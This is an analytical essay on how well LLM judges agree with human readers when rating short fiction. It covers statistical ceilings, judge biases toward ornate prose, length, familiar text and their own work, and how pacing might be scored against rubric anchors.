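| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The readers rated the two sets of stories nearly equally. They gave the AI stories slightly higher averages on every dimension except surprise, but only the differences in authenticity and elaboration were statistically significant. The judge scored the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 dimensions. On six of them, including originality and creativity, it gave every AI story a perfect 5.

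The judge gave every story a 5 on those six dimensions, so those scores couldn't be used to compare the five models. The evidence that it favours AI writing is strong for some dimensions and weak for others. For novelty, the judge put the AI stories 0.70 points ahead, while the readers put them 0.15 ahead. For creativity, the gaps were nearly the same, at 0.10 for the judge and 0.11 for the readers. The judge's main fault on creativity was that it gave nearly every story full marks, whoever wrote it.

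The model's scores for the human stories varied more, so Tutone and colleagues could check whether it ranked those stories as readers did. Agreement was strongest for elaboration, which mostly concerns detail and development, with a Kendall's tau of 0.31. The correlation was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The correlations for effectiveness, novelty, surprise and usefulness were too weak to distinguish from chance.

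How bad these figures are depends on the highest score a perfect judge could get, given how much the readers disagreed. The study doesn't report their agreement, but this ceiling was probably low. Each story had 2.2 ratings on average, and each reader rated only about four stories, so a story that happened to get two harsh readers would look worse than it was. If two readers' ratings typically correlated at 0.3, the averaged ratings would have a reliability of about 0.49, and a perfect judge would get a tau of about 0.49 as well. On that assumption, 0.31 is respectable and 0.23 is mediocre, but 0.01 is poor under any plausible ceiling.

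More ratings per story would have given a clearer answer. *CLIN* (2026), which tests LLM judges on 200 short Persian literary texts, had five people rate every text. If the correlation between readers were still 0.3, five ratings per story would raise the Pearson ceiling from 0.70 to 0.83.

### Good at ranking systems, poor at ranking stories

The results on HANNA look much better at first. Chhun, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*, built the dataset from 96 prompts, each answered by ten story-writing programs and one person. They compared human ratings of the stories with 72 automatic measures, many of which count overlapping words or compare a story with a reference text, and found that most of the measures matched the ratings only weakly.

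In their 2024 follow-up, Chhun and colleagues tried four language models as judges. The best was Beluga-13B, a small open model. When they averaged the scores for each program and ranked the programs, Beluga's ranking had an average tau of 0.70 with the readers' ranking. A single human rater got 0.73, but that figure is slightly inflated because the rater's own scores were part of the average. When they compared scores story by story, Beluga's tau fell to 0.25. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.70 means the judge and readers order 85% of pairs the same way, while 0.25 means they do so for about 62%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

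Some of that drop comes from inconsistency in the readers' ratings. Given their reliability, even a perfect judge would have had a tau of only about 0.44 on single stories, averaged over the six criteria. But most of the difference between 0.70 and 0.25 comes from averaging scores over each system's stories. Suppose that differences between systems make up a tenth of the variance in both the readers' scores and the judge's. Suppose also that the judge and readers agree perfectly about which systems are better, but that their scores for stories by the same system are unrelated. Their correlation across single stories is then 0.10. Averaging 96 stories per system shrinks the other nine tenths of the variance to 0.9/96, or about 0.009, so the correlation between system averages is 0.10/0.109, or about 0.91.

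This judge would produce an excellent leaderboard but wouldn't help a writer choose between two drafts by the same model. EQ-Bench averages 96 stories per model, so a good ranking of models on its leaderboard would be weak evidence that its individual grades are right. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that always go the same way. If a judge overrates one model's style compared with readers, it will still do so after 96 stories. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) likewise describes judges as good at ranking systems but moderate to weak at scoring single stories.

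HANNA's programs were also easy to tell apart. They date from 2022 or earlier, and some could barely write a coherent paragraph. Beluga's average scores were 1.49 for a program called HINT, 2.63 for GPT-2 and 3.42 for the human writers. Chhun and colleagues later added stories by five newer models, and Beluga's averages for those were all between 3.84 and 4.08. No people rated the new stories, so the 0.70 doesn't show whether Beluga ranked those five models correctly.

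Judges agree less with readers when the stories are closer in quality, even if the judges are just as accurate. Suppose a judge's scores equal the readers' plus a random error, and the two correlate at 0.70 for a mixed set of stories. With errors of the same size, the correlation would fall to 0.44 in a set whose quality varies half as much, and to 0.24 in one that varies a quarter as much. A judge that easily separates GPT-2 from a human writer may therefore have trouble separating two of today's best models.

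More detailed anchors don't automatically bring a judge's scores closer to those of readers. When Chhun and colleagues gave the judges HANNA's written guidelines, which describe each score from 1 to 5, the judges agreed with the readers less than when they had only the name and a short definition of the criterion. The guidelines themselves may partly explain this. For surprise, the lowest score covers both an ending that was obvious from the start and one that makes no sense, which are nearly opposite faults. The judges were also small or old models that may have struggled with longer instructions.

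The judges were very consistent. Across three runs, Beluga's scores had an ICC of 0.80 to 0.93 on the six criteria, much higher than the human raters', though this is evidence of reliability, not validity. Its explanations were weaker. Chhun and colleagues had people check 100 of them, and 31% of the explanations gave no evidence from the story for their claims.

HANNA's criteria and anchors are still in use. *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026), a study of methods for guiding story generation, had three people rate each story on an adapted version of HANNA's scales, then combined each method's ratings across eight story openings. Like HANNA's 0.70, a check against such combined ratings shows more about whether a judge can rank methods than about whether it can grade a story.

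### How a random rater could score 0.63

Some of the highest published agreement comes from a study of Persian children's stories. In *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation*, Habibzadeh, Khoshtab and colleagues (2026) asked models to write stories that illustrate proverbs. To choose a judge, they had three graduate students in computer engineering rate 80 stories, half written by people and half by GPT-4.1. They compared eight models' ratings with the students' and chose Gemini 2.5 Pro. They report that its agreement with the students was 0.87 on how well a story fits its proverb and 0.83 on overall quality.

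Both figures are the pooled reliability of four raters, the three students and Gemini. Pooled reliability is calculated with the same formula as in Amabile's consensual assessment technique, and it can be high even if one rater doesn't agree with the others. The three students alone had a pooled reliability of 0.82 for overall quality, which means that pairs of students correlated at about 0.60 on average. If a fourth rater gave random scores, three of the six pairs would still correlate at about 0.60 and the other three at about 0. The average would be 0.30, and the pooled reliability would be 0.63.

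The weakest judge was Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. When Habibzadeh and colleagues compared its ratings of overall quality with the students' average, agreement was −0.05, no better than chance. Agreement rose to 0.64 when its ratings were pooled with the students'.

The table compares Gemini's pooled figures with two calculated values, one for a fourth rater who gives random scores and one for a fourth student who agrees with the others as much as they agree with one another. The last column compares Gemini directly with the students' average.

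| Criterion | Three students | With a random rater (calculated) | With Gemini | With a fourth student (calculated) | Gemini against the students' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the proverb | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Creativity | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Fluency | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Suitability for children | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
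| Overall quality | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

Gemini performs much better than a random rater on every criterion and close to the level of a fourth student on most. It does worst on creativity, where adding it to the panel lowers reliability from 0.83 to 0.79, while another student would be expected to raise it to about 0.87. GPT-4o agreed better with the students' average on creativity, at 0.69, but Gemini was chosen as the best judge overall.

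Even the figures in the last column are somewhat higher than ordinary correlations would be, because they treat Gemini and the students' average as a panel of two. Without that step, the 0.72 for overall quality falls to about 0.56, and the 0.55 for creativity to about 0.38. The actual correlations could be higher than this if Gemini's scores were more spread out than the students' averages. The results are still good evidence for Gemini as a judge, and stronger than Beluga's 0.25 on HANNA, though one figure is an ICC and the other a tau.

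Habibzadeh and colleagues also ran a harder test. They had a model revise its own stories and showed people 40 pairs of first drafts and revisions. People preferred the revision in 65% of the pairs, but the changes in Gemini's scores were only weakly related to which version people preferred. The strongest correlation was 0.24, for creativity, and with only 40 pairs it could have been chance. Two drafts of one story differ much less in quality than a human story and an AI one, so we would expect weaker agreement.

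### Which readers?

All these figures depend on who did the rating. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) notes that HANNA's raters were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and not literary experts. The Torrance tests used experts, and Tutone and colleagues recruited a mixture.

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, shows that a judge's agreement with human readers can depend heavily on which readers are used for comparison. The study used 1,600 summaries of news articles, not fiction. Three experts and five online workers had rated every summary on the same four criteria with the same instructions. The scores from one judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, correlated at 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the workers' ratings.

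The workers do not appear to have been careless, because their average ratings had a reliability of about 0.83, compared with 0.79 for the experts on coherence. By the square-root rule, a judge could reach a correlation of about 0.91 with the workers' ratings. The experts predicted those ratings no better than the judge did. The workers' scores depended partly on which article a summary came from and hardly at all on which system wrote it, although the ratings were supposed to measure differences between systems.

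The cause isn't clear, but the difference may come from the procedure as much as from expertise. The experts rated in two rounds and could see one another's scores before the second, while the workers rated once and alone. In either case, the ceiling formula did not predict the difference, because it depends only on the panel's reliability.

Fiction has a similar problem. In Kaufman and colleagues' study, published poets and students each gave poems reliable pooled ratings, but the two groups' ratings correlated at only 0.22. HANNA has only one group of raters, so it can't be used to check for the same disagreement. Of the 13 datasets Narayanan examined, only the news summaries allowed this comparison text by text.

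The question matters less for simple criteria. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) tested a judge on 100 AI stories, using criteria such as genre, tone, completeness and whether the story follows its prompt. People agreed with one another 91.6% of the time, and the judge agreed with their combined answer 89.9% of the time. These raw percentages are not corrected for chance, so they may overstate both kinds of agreement. Even so, a current model can plausibly recognize a ghost story about as well as a person can. The workers, the experts and the judge might all disagree, though, about whether the story is any good.

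### What about the newest judges?

Most judges in these studies are old by late-2026 standards. Beluga dates from 2023, Llama-3.3 from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025. A brief search in December 2026 found no study that compares a judge released in the second half of 2026 with human readers of fiction.

The closest recent evidence comes from another field. *InsightPro* (2026) had three experts and several LLM judges score 72 research ideas on six dimensions. Stronger judges agreed more with the experts, and the weakest correlated with them at 0.43. GPT-6 Astra, which had also generated the ideas, correlated with the experts at 0.59, while the experts correlated with one another at 0.57. Astra was therefore about as good as another expert, but it could still improve. When experts correlate with one another at 0.57, a perfect judge would correlate at about 0.75 with one of them and 0.89 with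 the average of all three.

Stronger judges may well make similar progress on fiction, though that may depend on which readers they are compared with. In Narayanan's test, moving from the smallest Qwen model to one 64 times its size raised the correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55. The correlation with the online workers was 0.03 for the smallest model and 0.04 for the largest.

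## What do the judges reward that readers do not?

Averaging over many stories removes a judge's random errors but not its biases. Researchers suspect LLM judges of favouring ornate prose, length, familiar wording and their own writing, and of letting one strength raise every score. The evidence is much stronger for some of these biases than for others.

### Ornament taken for skill

Surge AI runs a leaderboard called Hemingway-bench. Professional screenwriters, poets, copyeditors and other experienced writers have made over 5,000 comparisons between pairs of texts without knowing which model wrote which. The prompts range from bedtime stories to emails to a landlord. Surge also checked EQ-Bench's judge against expert writers and reports that the two agreed "as little as 43% of the time", which is below chance.

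"As little as" means that 43% is the lowest result, and the lowest of several results can be partly bad luck. A judge that guessed at random would agree with the experts on 43 or fewer of 100 pairs about one time in ten. Surge also chose its own examples, and it sells human evaluation, so it gains if automatic judges look bad. Judges can do much better: Fein and colleagues found 73% agreement for the best untrained judge, though with other stories and other readers.

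In Surge's main example, a user asked for a short story about moving from high school to college, in the style of the American novelist Rita Mae Brown. Model A, which then ranked second on EQ-Bench, filled its story with figures of speech. Surge's reviewer counted four metaphors in the first five sentences and called the effect "excessive to the point of parody". The story also continues far past the move to college, and by the end the narrator has a law degree, two novels and an ex-wife. The reviewer credited it with some of Brown's Southern voice and feminism, but several expert judges unanimously preferred the story by Model B, Gemini 3 Flash.

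EQ-Bench's judge chose Model A. In this pairwise test it used nine criteria and showed the strength of each preference with plus signs.

| Criterion | Preferred story | Plus signs |
|---|---|---|
| Character authenticity and insight | A | 5 |
| Interesting and original | A | 4 |
| Writing quality | A | 4 |
| Coherence | A | 3 |
| Instruction following | A | 4 |
| World and atmosphere | A | 4 |
| Avoids clichés | A | 4 |
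| Avoids verbosity | B | 1 |
| Avoids poetic overload | B | 2 |

The judge did detect the overwriting, since it preferred B on the two criteria that name it. But it still gave A a clear win for writing quality, where overwriting should count. It even preferred A for following instructions, although much of the story isn't about the transition that the user asked for. The plus signs add up to 28 for A and 3 for B, although experts liked B more. Including the right fault in a rubric therefore doesn't guarantee that the judge will pick the story experts prefer.

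The same thing happened with a much plainer piece, a text message that a distraught mother wanted help writing to her partner. The judge preferred a formal letter that read like a list of frequently asked questions. The letter promised the partner time with the children, although the prompt said she was leaving them with him. The judge praised its "clear organization, transitions, and varied sentence structure", which are merits in an essay rather than a text message. In both examples, the judge seems to have rewarded a feature whether or not it suited the piece.

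### Style before events

Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Style over Story*, looked for a similar leaning without using finished prose. They wrote 200 one-sentence constraints for a story, 50 each on events, characters, setting and style, and had six commercial models choose among them in 8,820 runs. In the main version, a model picked 20 from a shuffled list that didn't show the categories.

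The models chose style constraints 1.78 times as often as event constraints. A typical set of 20 had about seven on style, five on setting and four each on events and characters. Within style, the models favoured tone and mood and tended to avoid imitating a named author. When Jung and colleagues told the models to be creative, they chose fewer event and character constraints and more setting constraints, but the share of style constraints stayed the same.

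Ease doesn't explain why models prefer style constraints, at least for GPT-4.1, which had the strongest preference for style of the six. Jung and colleagues gave that model two further versions of the task, one asking for the constraints that would make the best story and the other for those that would be easiest to carry out. It chose 11% fewer style constraints when asked for the easiest.

This is indirect evidence about judging, because planning a story is a different task from grading one. No people made the same choices for comparison, and novelists might also pick seven constraints on style. But if judges share this leaning, a rubric such as EQ-Bench's, with seven of its 22 criteria on prose, would not offset it.

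### Length and vocabulary

*Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024) compared 60 models with 60 people. Each wrote stories of about five sentences around three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Three kinds of judge then rated the stories for creativity from 1 to 5. The "experts" were two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience, the lay readers were 96 people recruited online, and the LLM judges were versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4.

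| Judges | Human stories | AI stories | AI lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | −1.25 |
| Lay readers | 2.45 | 3.65 | +1.20 |
| LLM judges | 2.41 | 4.26 | +1.85 |

Ismayilzada and colleagues then tested which measurable features of the stories predicted their ratings. The number of different words in a story was the strongest positive predictor of the LLM judges' ratings, with a standardized weight of 0.42. It predicted lay readers' ratings almost as strongly (0.37) but had no clear link to the experts' ratings (0.03). Experts gave higher ratings to stories whose content differed from other stories written around the same words (0.56), while lay readers (−0.32) and LLM judges (−0.58) rated such stories lower.

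In a five-sentence story, using more distinct words mostly means writing longer sentences, so this looks like a preference for length. But the analysis didn't account for who wrote each story, and the AI stories were both longer and more alike, so a judge that preferred them for some other reason would have produced much the same weights.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, measured the effect of length more directly. They had two small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, judge pairs of very short stories at each stage of training. When Zephyr was asked which story was more creative, doubling a story's length raised its chance of winning by 8 percentage points before this training and by about 14 with the final model. For OLMo-2, the effect rose from almost nothing to about 7 points. But when asked which story was *better*, OLMo-2 favoured the shorter one, and training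 strengthened that preference.

Length bias therefore depends on the model and the question. It may also depend on whether a right answer exists, which it doesn't for fiction. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, a 2026 study of exam marking, found no length bias in judges that had the official answer and a list of what each part was worth. It also found that the official answer mattered far more than the rest of the rubric.

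### Familiar text

A language model works by assigning probabilities to the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Perplexity* measures how poorly it predicts a text. If the model gave probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

If a model gave every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. A string of clichés might score 3, because its words are easier to predict.

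Nik Khah and Bahreini describe a 2024 study by Wataoka and colleagues, in which language-model judges scored low-perplexity (more predictable) text higher than people did. If that holds for fiction, a judge would reward the most predictable stories, though a criterion such as originality should do nearly the opposite.

But readers may also prefer predictable text. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, AAAI 2025) used perplexity itself as a grade, without asking the model for any judgment, on eight datasets that people had already rated. For criteria about the quality of the text, such as fluency and readability, perplexity correlated with the human ratings at 0.51, compared with 0.44 for the prompted judges' scores.

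Averaged over all criteria for HANNA's stories, agreement was 0.24 for perplexity, 0.26 for judges given only a criterion's name, and 0.32 for judges given a full rubric. However, Chhun and colleagues, using other models on the same stories, found that detailed guidelines made agreement worse. Across all the datasets, full rubrics helped most with criteria about engaging the reader, such as empathy and surprise, and helped little with the others.

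This study shows that a judge could rely on familiarity and still look fairly accurate, especially on stories by older programs, whose oddest sentences were often faulty. It compares perplexity with people's ratings, so it doesn't show that judges actually do this.

Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether training makes a judge prefer predictable writing. Training did make the models' own stories more predictable. OLMo-2's became 7% to 9% less surprising per token, and Zephyr's about 24% less, as measured by a model from the other family. But the models' judgments hardly changed. When they were asked which story was better, none increased its preference for the more predictable one by as much as a percentage point on the best estimate, and the upper limit on the increase was about five points for the pairs that differed most. Both models are very small by current standards, so larger judges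 could behave differently.

The researchers also tried and failed to produce stories that were less predictable but just as good. When they made the model choose its words more randomly, one story had a map showing a river that, a line later, hadn't existed for centuries. In a blind comparison of eight pairs, they preferred the more predictable story in six. So a judge that gives surprising text lower scores may just be penalizing nonsense.

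As a check, Nik Khah and Bahreini paired stories with copies whose words had been put in random order. One version of Zephyr chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time when asked which text was more creative, but chose the real story 88% of the time when asked which was better. The model apparently treated "creative" as "unusual", which is a possible reading when the criterion is just that one word.

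### A judge's own work

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text that it or a similar model wrote. It matters for leaderboards such as EQ-Bench, where Claude models have graded stories by other Claude models. It is hard to measure because a strong model's stories may deserve the high scores it gives them.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used Jung and colleagues' 200 constraints to separate the two explanations. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each made 30 selections of 20 constraints. Every model then graded all 300 selections on a seven-point scale, without knowing which model had made each one.

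Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. Grok 4.3 and a small Qwen model rated their own selections clearly lower. When Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, the average self-preference fell to 0.003 points.

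Labels had a much larger effect. Judges scored a selection about 0.4 points higher when the prompt labeled it as their own than as another language model's, whether or not the label was true. All ten judges showed this bias. A benchmark can avoid it by hiding the author, but that won't help if a judge recognizes its own prose.

The selections contained no prose, so the experiment couldn't test for that. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found self-preference in the grading of code and health answers. The bias was stronger when the judge recognized its own output. It remained among the texts the judge found most predictable, though only barely for the health answers, so familiarity doesn't seem to explain all of it. Neither study shows how large the effect is for finished stories.

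### One impression, many scores

Thorndike also first defined the halo effect, in 1920, according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024). The Rita Mae Brown comparison looks like an example of it, since lavish prose might explain a high score for atmosphere, but not for coherence or for following instructions.

In Ismayilzada and colleagues' study, the LLM judges' scores for creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness correlated with one another at 0.92 to 0.99, compared with 0.83 to 0.89 for the experts' scores and 0.64 to 0.74 for lay readers'. The LLM judges' correlations are so high that their four scores give little more information than one. But scores for originality and effectiveness should sometimes differ, since a story can be original and make no sense.

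Some of the overlap between criteria is real, so high correlations don't prove a halo effect. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to allow for this with school essays. The method estimates each score from the essay's overall quality and the judge's strictness, then checks whether the remaining errors are correlated across criteria. On the first set of essays, the typical correlation was 0.19 for the LLM judges, and 0.36 and 0.47 for the trained human raters. On the second set, it was 0.37 for the LLM judges, and 0.53 and 0.59 for the human raters.

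By that measure, LLM judges have no more of a halo problem than people do, and perhaps less. But an earlier comparison in the same study, which used different essays for the judges and the people, suggested the opposite, and Sunkavalli considers the question open. The evidence is clearer that sending each criterion to the judge in a separate request reduces the problem. Doing so cut the typical correlation from 0.31 to 0.16 and helped five of the six judges tested.

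Adding more criteria to a single request could make things worse. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, warns that the score for each new criterion can be influenced by the other scores, and that judges tend to ignore whatever the list leaves out.

### Do the judges just have ordinary taste?

In Ismayilzada and colleagues' study, the LLM judges and lay readers both preferred the AI stories, and for similar reasons, but the experts disagreed. Part of what looks like a fault in the judges may therefore be a difference between lay and expert readers, and it isn't a mistake to enjoy rich vocabulary and a familiar plot.

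The experts in that study may also have marked stories down for seeming artificial, since they had to guess whether a person or an AI had written each one and were right 94% of the time. However, lay readers guessed correctly 81% of the time and still preferred the AI stories.

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) compared the preferences of better-qualified experts with those of lay readers. Twenty-eight writers, nearly all from leading graduate writing programs, and three AI models wrote short passages in the style of 50 well-known authors. The writers then judged one another's passages against the AI versions, as did 131 lay readers, without knowing who had written what. When the models worked from a prompt with sample passages, the experts preferred the human version in 82.7% of pairs, and the lay readers preferred it in 44.0%.

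Chakrabarty and Dhillon then trained GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of the authors. After that, the experts preferred the AI version in 62.2% of pairs and the lay readers in 68.9%. The experts had evidently disliked something about the earlier passages rather than AI writing as such. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest it was the clichés, awkward phrasing and ornamental language that the training removed.

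The two groups also gave different reasons. Lay readers praised writing that flowed and was easy to follow, and called passages moving or beautiful without explaining how they achieved that effect. The experts pointed to particular lines, discussed the narrator's voice and the characters' inner lives, and criticized repetition and overwriting. David Foster Wallace was famous for long sentences, but one lay reader complained that the sentences in an imitation of him were "unbearably long".

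*The Reader is the Metric* found a similar divide by modelling the preferences of 101 readers from five earlier studies. One group, mostly lay readers, relied more on readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. The other, mostly experts, gave more weight to themes, sentence rhythm and changes of mood. Business students preferred AI texts 58% of the time, and professional writers and critics only 2%. Those figures exaggerate the difference in taste, because the students compared a small model's texts with those of average writers, while the professionals compared AI stories with stories from *The New Yorker*.

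Even so, the judges only partly share lay readers' taste. The LLM judges in Ismayilzada and colleagues' study preferred AI stories by 1.85 points, compared with 1.20 for the lay readers. Tutone and colleagues' mixed group of readers rated human and AI stories almost equally, while their judge favoured the AI stories on every dimension. Lay readers also don't share a single taste. Those in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study barely agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.07 to 0.22, against 0.41 to 0.67 for the experts on writing quality). Their 44% is close enough to an even split that they may have had no real preference between the prompted AI passages and the human ones.

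How well an LLM judge's scores predict human preferences can also depend on the criterion. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), a judge's novelty scores predicted the preferences of both experts and ordinary readers. Its scores for "pragmaticality", roughly whether the wording suits its context, predicted only ordinary readers' preferences.

### Which readers should a rubric represent?

Whose taste a judge should match depends on what the stories are for. An app that writes bedtime stories should probably satisfy parents and children, even if a novelist would find the stories bland. A literary magazine that uses a judge to sort submissions needs one that matches its editors' taste. The choice is harder for a public leaderboard, because its users include both general and literary readers, and most of them will look at a single number.

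EQ-Bench's criteria come closer to expert taste. "Purple Prose", "Overwrought" and "Tell-Don't-Show" are typical complaints in writing workshops. But without anchors, the judge applies its own threshold, which may be closer to a lay reader's. The leaderboard could then reward prose that experts dislike, even though its criteria make it appear to reflect their opinion.

Rubric writers should choose their readers before collecting ratings, because combining groups can hide what each one thinks. If we weight the experts and lay readers in Ismayilzada and colleagues' study equally, the human stories average 3.02 for creativity and the AI stories 2.99, even though each group rated the two sets more than a point apart, in opposite directions.

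## Can pacing be scored against anchors?

After choosing their readers, rubric writers have to put into words what those readers respond to. Pacing, the way a story distributes its words over the time and events it tells, is one of the harder qualities to describe. Most readers can say that a chapter drags or an ending feels rushed, but far fewer could describe good pacing precisely enough for an anchor.

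### Story time and text

The usual starting point is *Narrative Discourse* by the French critic Gérard Genette, which appeared in English in 1980. Genette compared how long events last in the story with how much text they take up. The comparison gives five basic speeds:

- *Ellipsis*: time passes in the story, but the text skips it.
- *Summary*: a few lines cover hours or years.
- *Scene*: events take about as long to read as to happen, as in most dialogue.
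- *Slow-down*: events take longer to read than to happen.
- *Pause*: the story's clock stops while the text goes on, usually to describe something.

Genette treated slow-down as little more than a theoretical possibility, and later critics gave it a place beside the other four.

We can calculate these speeds by dividing the story time a passage covers by its length. In an invented 1,000-word story, for example, Ada's brother Joe is three weeks overdue from a fishing trip.

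| What happens | Speed | Words | Story minutes | Minutes per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hall, with Joe's coat still on its hook | Pause | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Ada digs the garden all afternoon | Summary | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| A neighbour tells her to stop waiting | Scene | 400 | 2 | 0.5 |
| The evening, which the text skips | Ellipsis | 0 | 180 | none (no words) |
| A knock, and Ada crosses the hall | Slow-down | 200 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
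| She opens the door to Joe | Scene | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The story covers 482.7 minutes in 1,000 words, an average of 48.3 minutes per 100 words, but no part of it moves at close to that speed. The afternoon and the missing evening account for 480 of the minutes, so the average mostly reflects how long Ada spent in the garden and then alone. If she had gardened for two hours instead of five, the average would drop to 30.3, and a reader would hardly notice the difference.

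The pause to describe the hall could come later, when Ada has already crossed it and has her hand on the latch. The coat, which was scenery at the start of the story, would then delay the opening of the door, and the reader would have to read about it while wondering who knocked.

The last scene could also move to the front, so that Joe comes home in the first paragraph and the rest is a flashback. Ada's walk across the hall would still take 200 words, but the reader would already know who is outside, and the walk may then feel much too long.

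All three versions have the same average and the same spread of speeds, so adding a standard deviation wouldn't tell them apart. They differ in where the slow passages fall and what the reader is waiting for at the time.

Even the raw numbers can be uncertain. *NARRABENCH* (Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper, 2025) turns Genette's idea of duration into three questions for language models: how much time is passing now, how much has passed since the previous scene, and how much has passed in all. It classes all three as having a single correct answer. That holds if the story gives the times, but "all afternoon" could mean three hours or five. A pacing score also depends on suspense, which the paper classes as something on which readers may reasonably differ.

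Hamilton and colleagues also surveyed 78 benchmarks for narrative understanding, half of which had no available data. They classified four as testing the order of events and none as testing duration. We therefore know little about how well models can estimate story time, let alone judge whether a story uses it well.

### What the criteria catch and miss

In their Torrance-based tests for creative writing, Chakrabarty and colleagues judge pacing by whether the story's compression and stretching of time feel "appropriate and balanced". A second test is whether the story shows insight into the balance between scene and summary.

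"Appropriate" is a good word because it allows a passage to be slow for a reason, but "balanced" is more doubtful. Hemingway's "Hills Like White Elephants", which Chakrabarty and colleagues cite as a model of subtext, is almost entirely one conversation, so a judge that took "balance" literally could fail the story on the second test.

EQ-Bench's "Meandering" criterion covers a different problem, text that wanders without advancing the story. It doesn't cover rushing, since a story can hurry through its best event without meandering. A judge might also mark Ada's walk across the hall as meandering because it spends 200 words on twelve seconds.

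A penalty for too much summary would catch some of that rushing. One of Chakrabarty and colleagues' experts noticed the fault in some AI stories, which would "rapidly accelerate through time" after the first scene. EQ-Bench's "Tell-Don't-Show" is close to such a penalty, though it also covers characters who announce their feelings. But summary suits Ada's afternoon in the garden. Turning five hours of digging into a scene would avoid the penalty and make the story worse.

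When the experts explained their answers, they focused on whether the pacing served a purpose. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' summary of the comments, stories failed for being too slow or too fast "without purpose", for overlong descriptions and for jarring shifts in time. Stories passed when they varied their rhythm and moved skilfully between past and present. Since both passing and failing stories shifted in time, a judge can't decide whether the pacing works just by finding a shift.

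### Agreement on the pacing test

Chakrabarty and colleagues give separate results for each test. The percentages show how often an expert passed a story from each source.

| Test | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 | *The New Yorker* | Agreement among experts (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | 8.3% | 52.8% | 61.1% | 94.4% | 0.39 |
| Scene and summary | 8.3% | 50.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 0.27 |

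A kappa of 0.39 means two experts gave the same answer about pacing for roughly 70% of the stories, compared with 50% by chance. Most of this seemingly moderate agreement may come from the large differences between the four sources.

If each expert ignored the story and said yes at random, at the rate in the table for that story's source, two experts would agree 69% of the time. That gives a kappa of 0.38, almost exactly the real figure. For scene and summary, the same calculation gives 0.35, which is higher than the real figure.

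The experts clearly agreed that *The New Yorker*'s stories were better paced than ChatGPT's, but the figures show almost no sign of agreement about which of two GPT-4 stories was better paced. The study had only 12 stories from each source, so it could easily have missed some agreement. Still, a developer who wants to train a model on pacing scores needs to compare stories by the same model, and even experts may not provide a stable standard for that.

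The AI stories may also have had unusual pacing problems. The models' first drafts were too short, so Chakrabarty and colleagues had each model expand its story, up to 20 times, until it was within 200 words of the human one. This expansion could have produced some of the repetition and drawn-out endings that the experts disliked.

The three models, all from 2023, did as badly on pacing as on the full set of tests. Their kappa with the experts' majority answer was 0.05 for GPT-3.5, 0 for GPT-4 and −0.22 for Claude. A judge could have scored well just by passing *The New Yorker*'s stories and failing ChatGPT's, so disagreement among the experts doesn't explain the low scores.

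### Anchors that don't mention pacing

Liu and colleagues' 1-to-10 version of the tests has anchors. A 10 means "publication-ready control of this metric", a 6 means the skill is present but unreliable, and a 2 means it fundamentally isn't working. The same descriptions serve all 14 criteria, so they set how good the pacing must be for each score without defining good pacing.

The rest of the prompt fills part of the gap by explaining compression and stretching with examples, such as a dropped glass whose fall takes far longer to read about than to happen. It then asks the judge to list the scenes that use either technique and argue whether each one succeeds.

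Small models trained on the resulting scores had trouble learning to score pacing. The most accurate one reached a weighted kappa of 0.36 with its teachers on pacing and 0.29 on scene and summary, compared with an average of 0.52 over all 14 criteria. One possible reason is that the teachers applied these two criteria less consistently.

Models that wrote out their reasoning also got stuck repeating themselves most often when scoring pacing. Two of the models did this about 11% or 12% of the time, and the third did it 5% of the time. One model repeatedly wrote that the story used compression to pass quickly over periods that weren't crucial to the plot. That is true of nearly every story, which may be why the model had no obvious place to stop.

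Better anchors would have to mention the purpose of the pacing. A low anchor might be "The text lingers where nothing is at stake, or skips an event it has led the reader to expect," which fits the version of Ada's story that begins with Joe's return. A high anchor might be "The slowest passages come where the reader most wants to know what happens next," which fits the version with the coat at the door.

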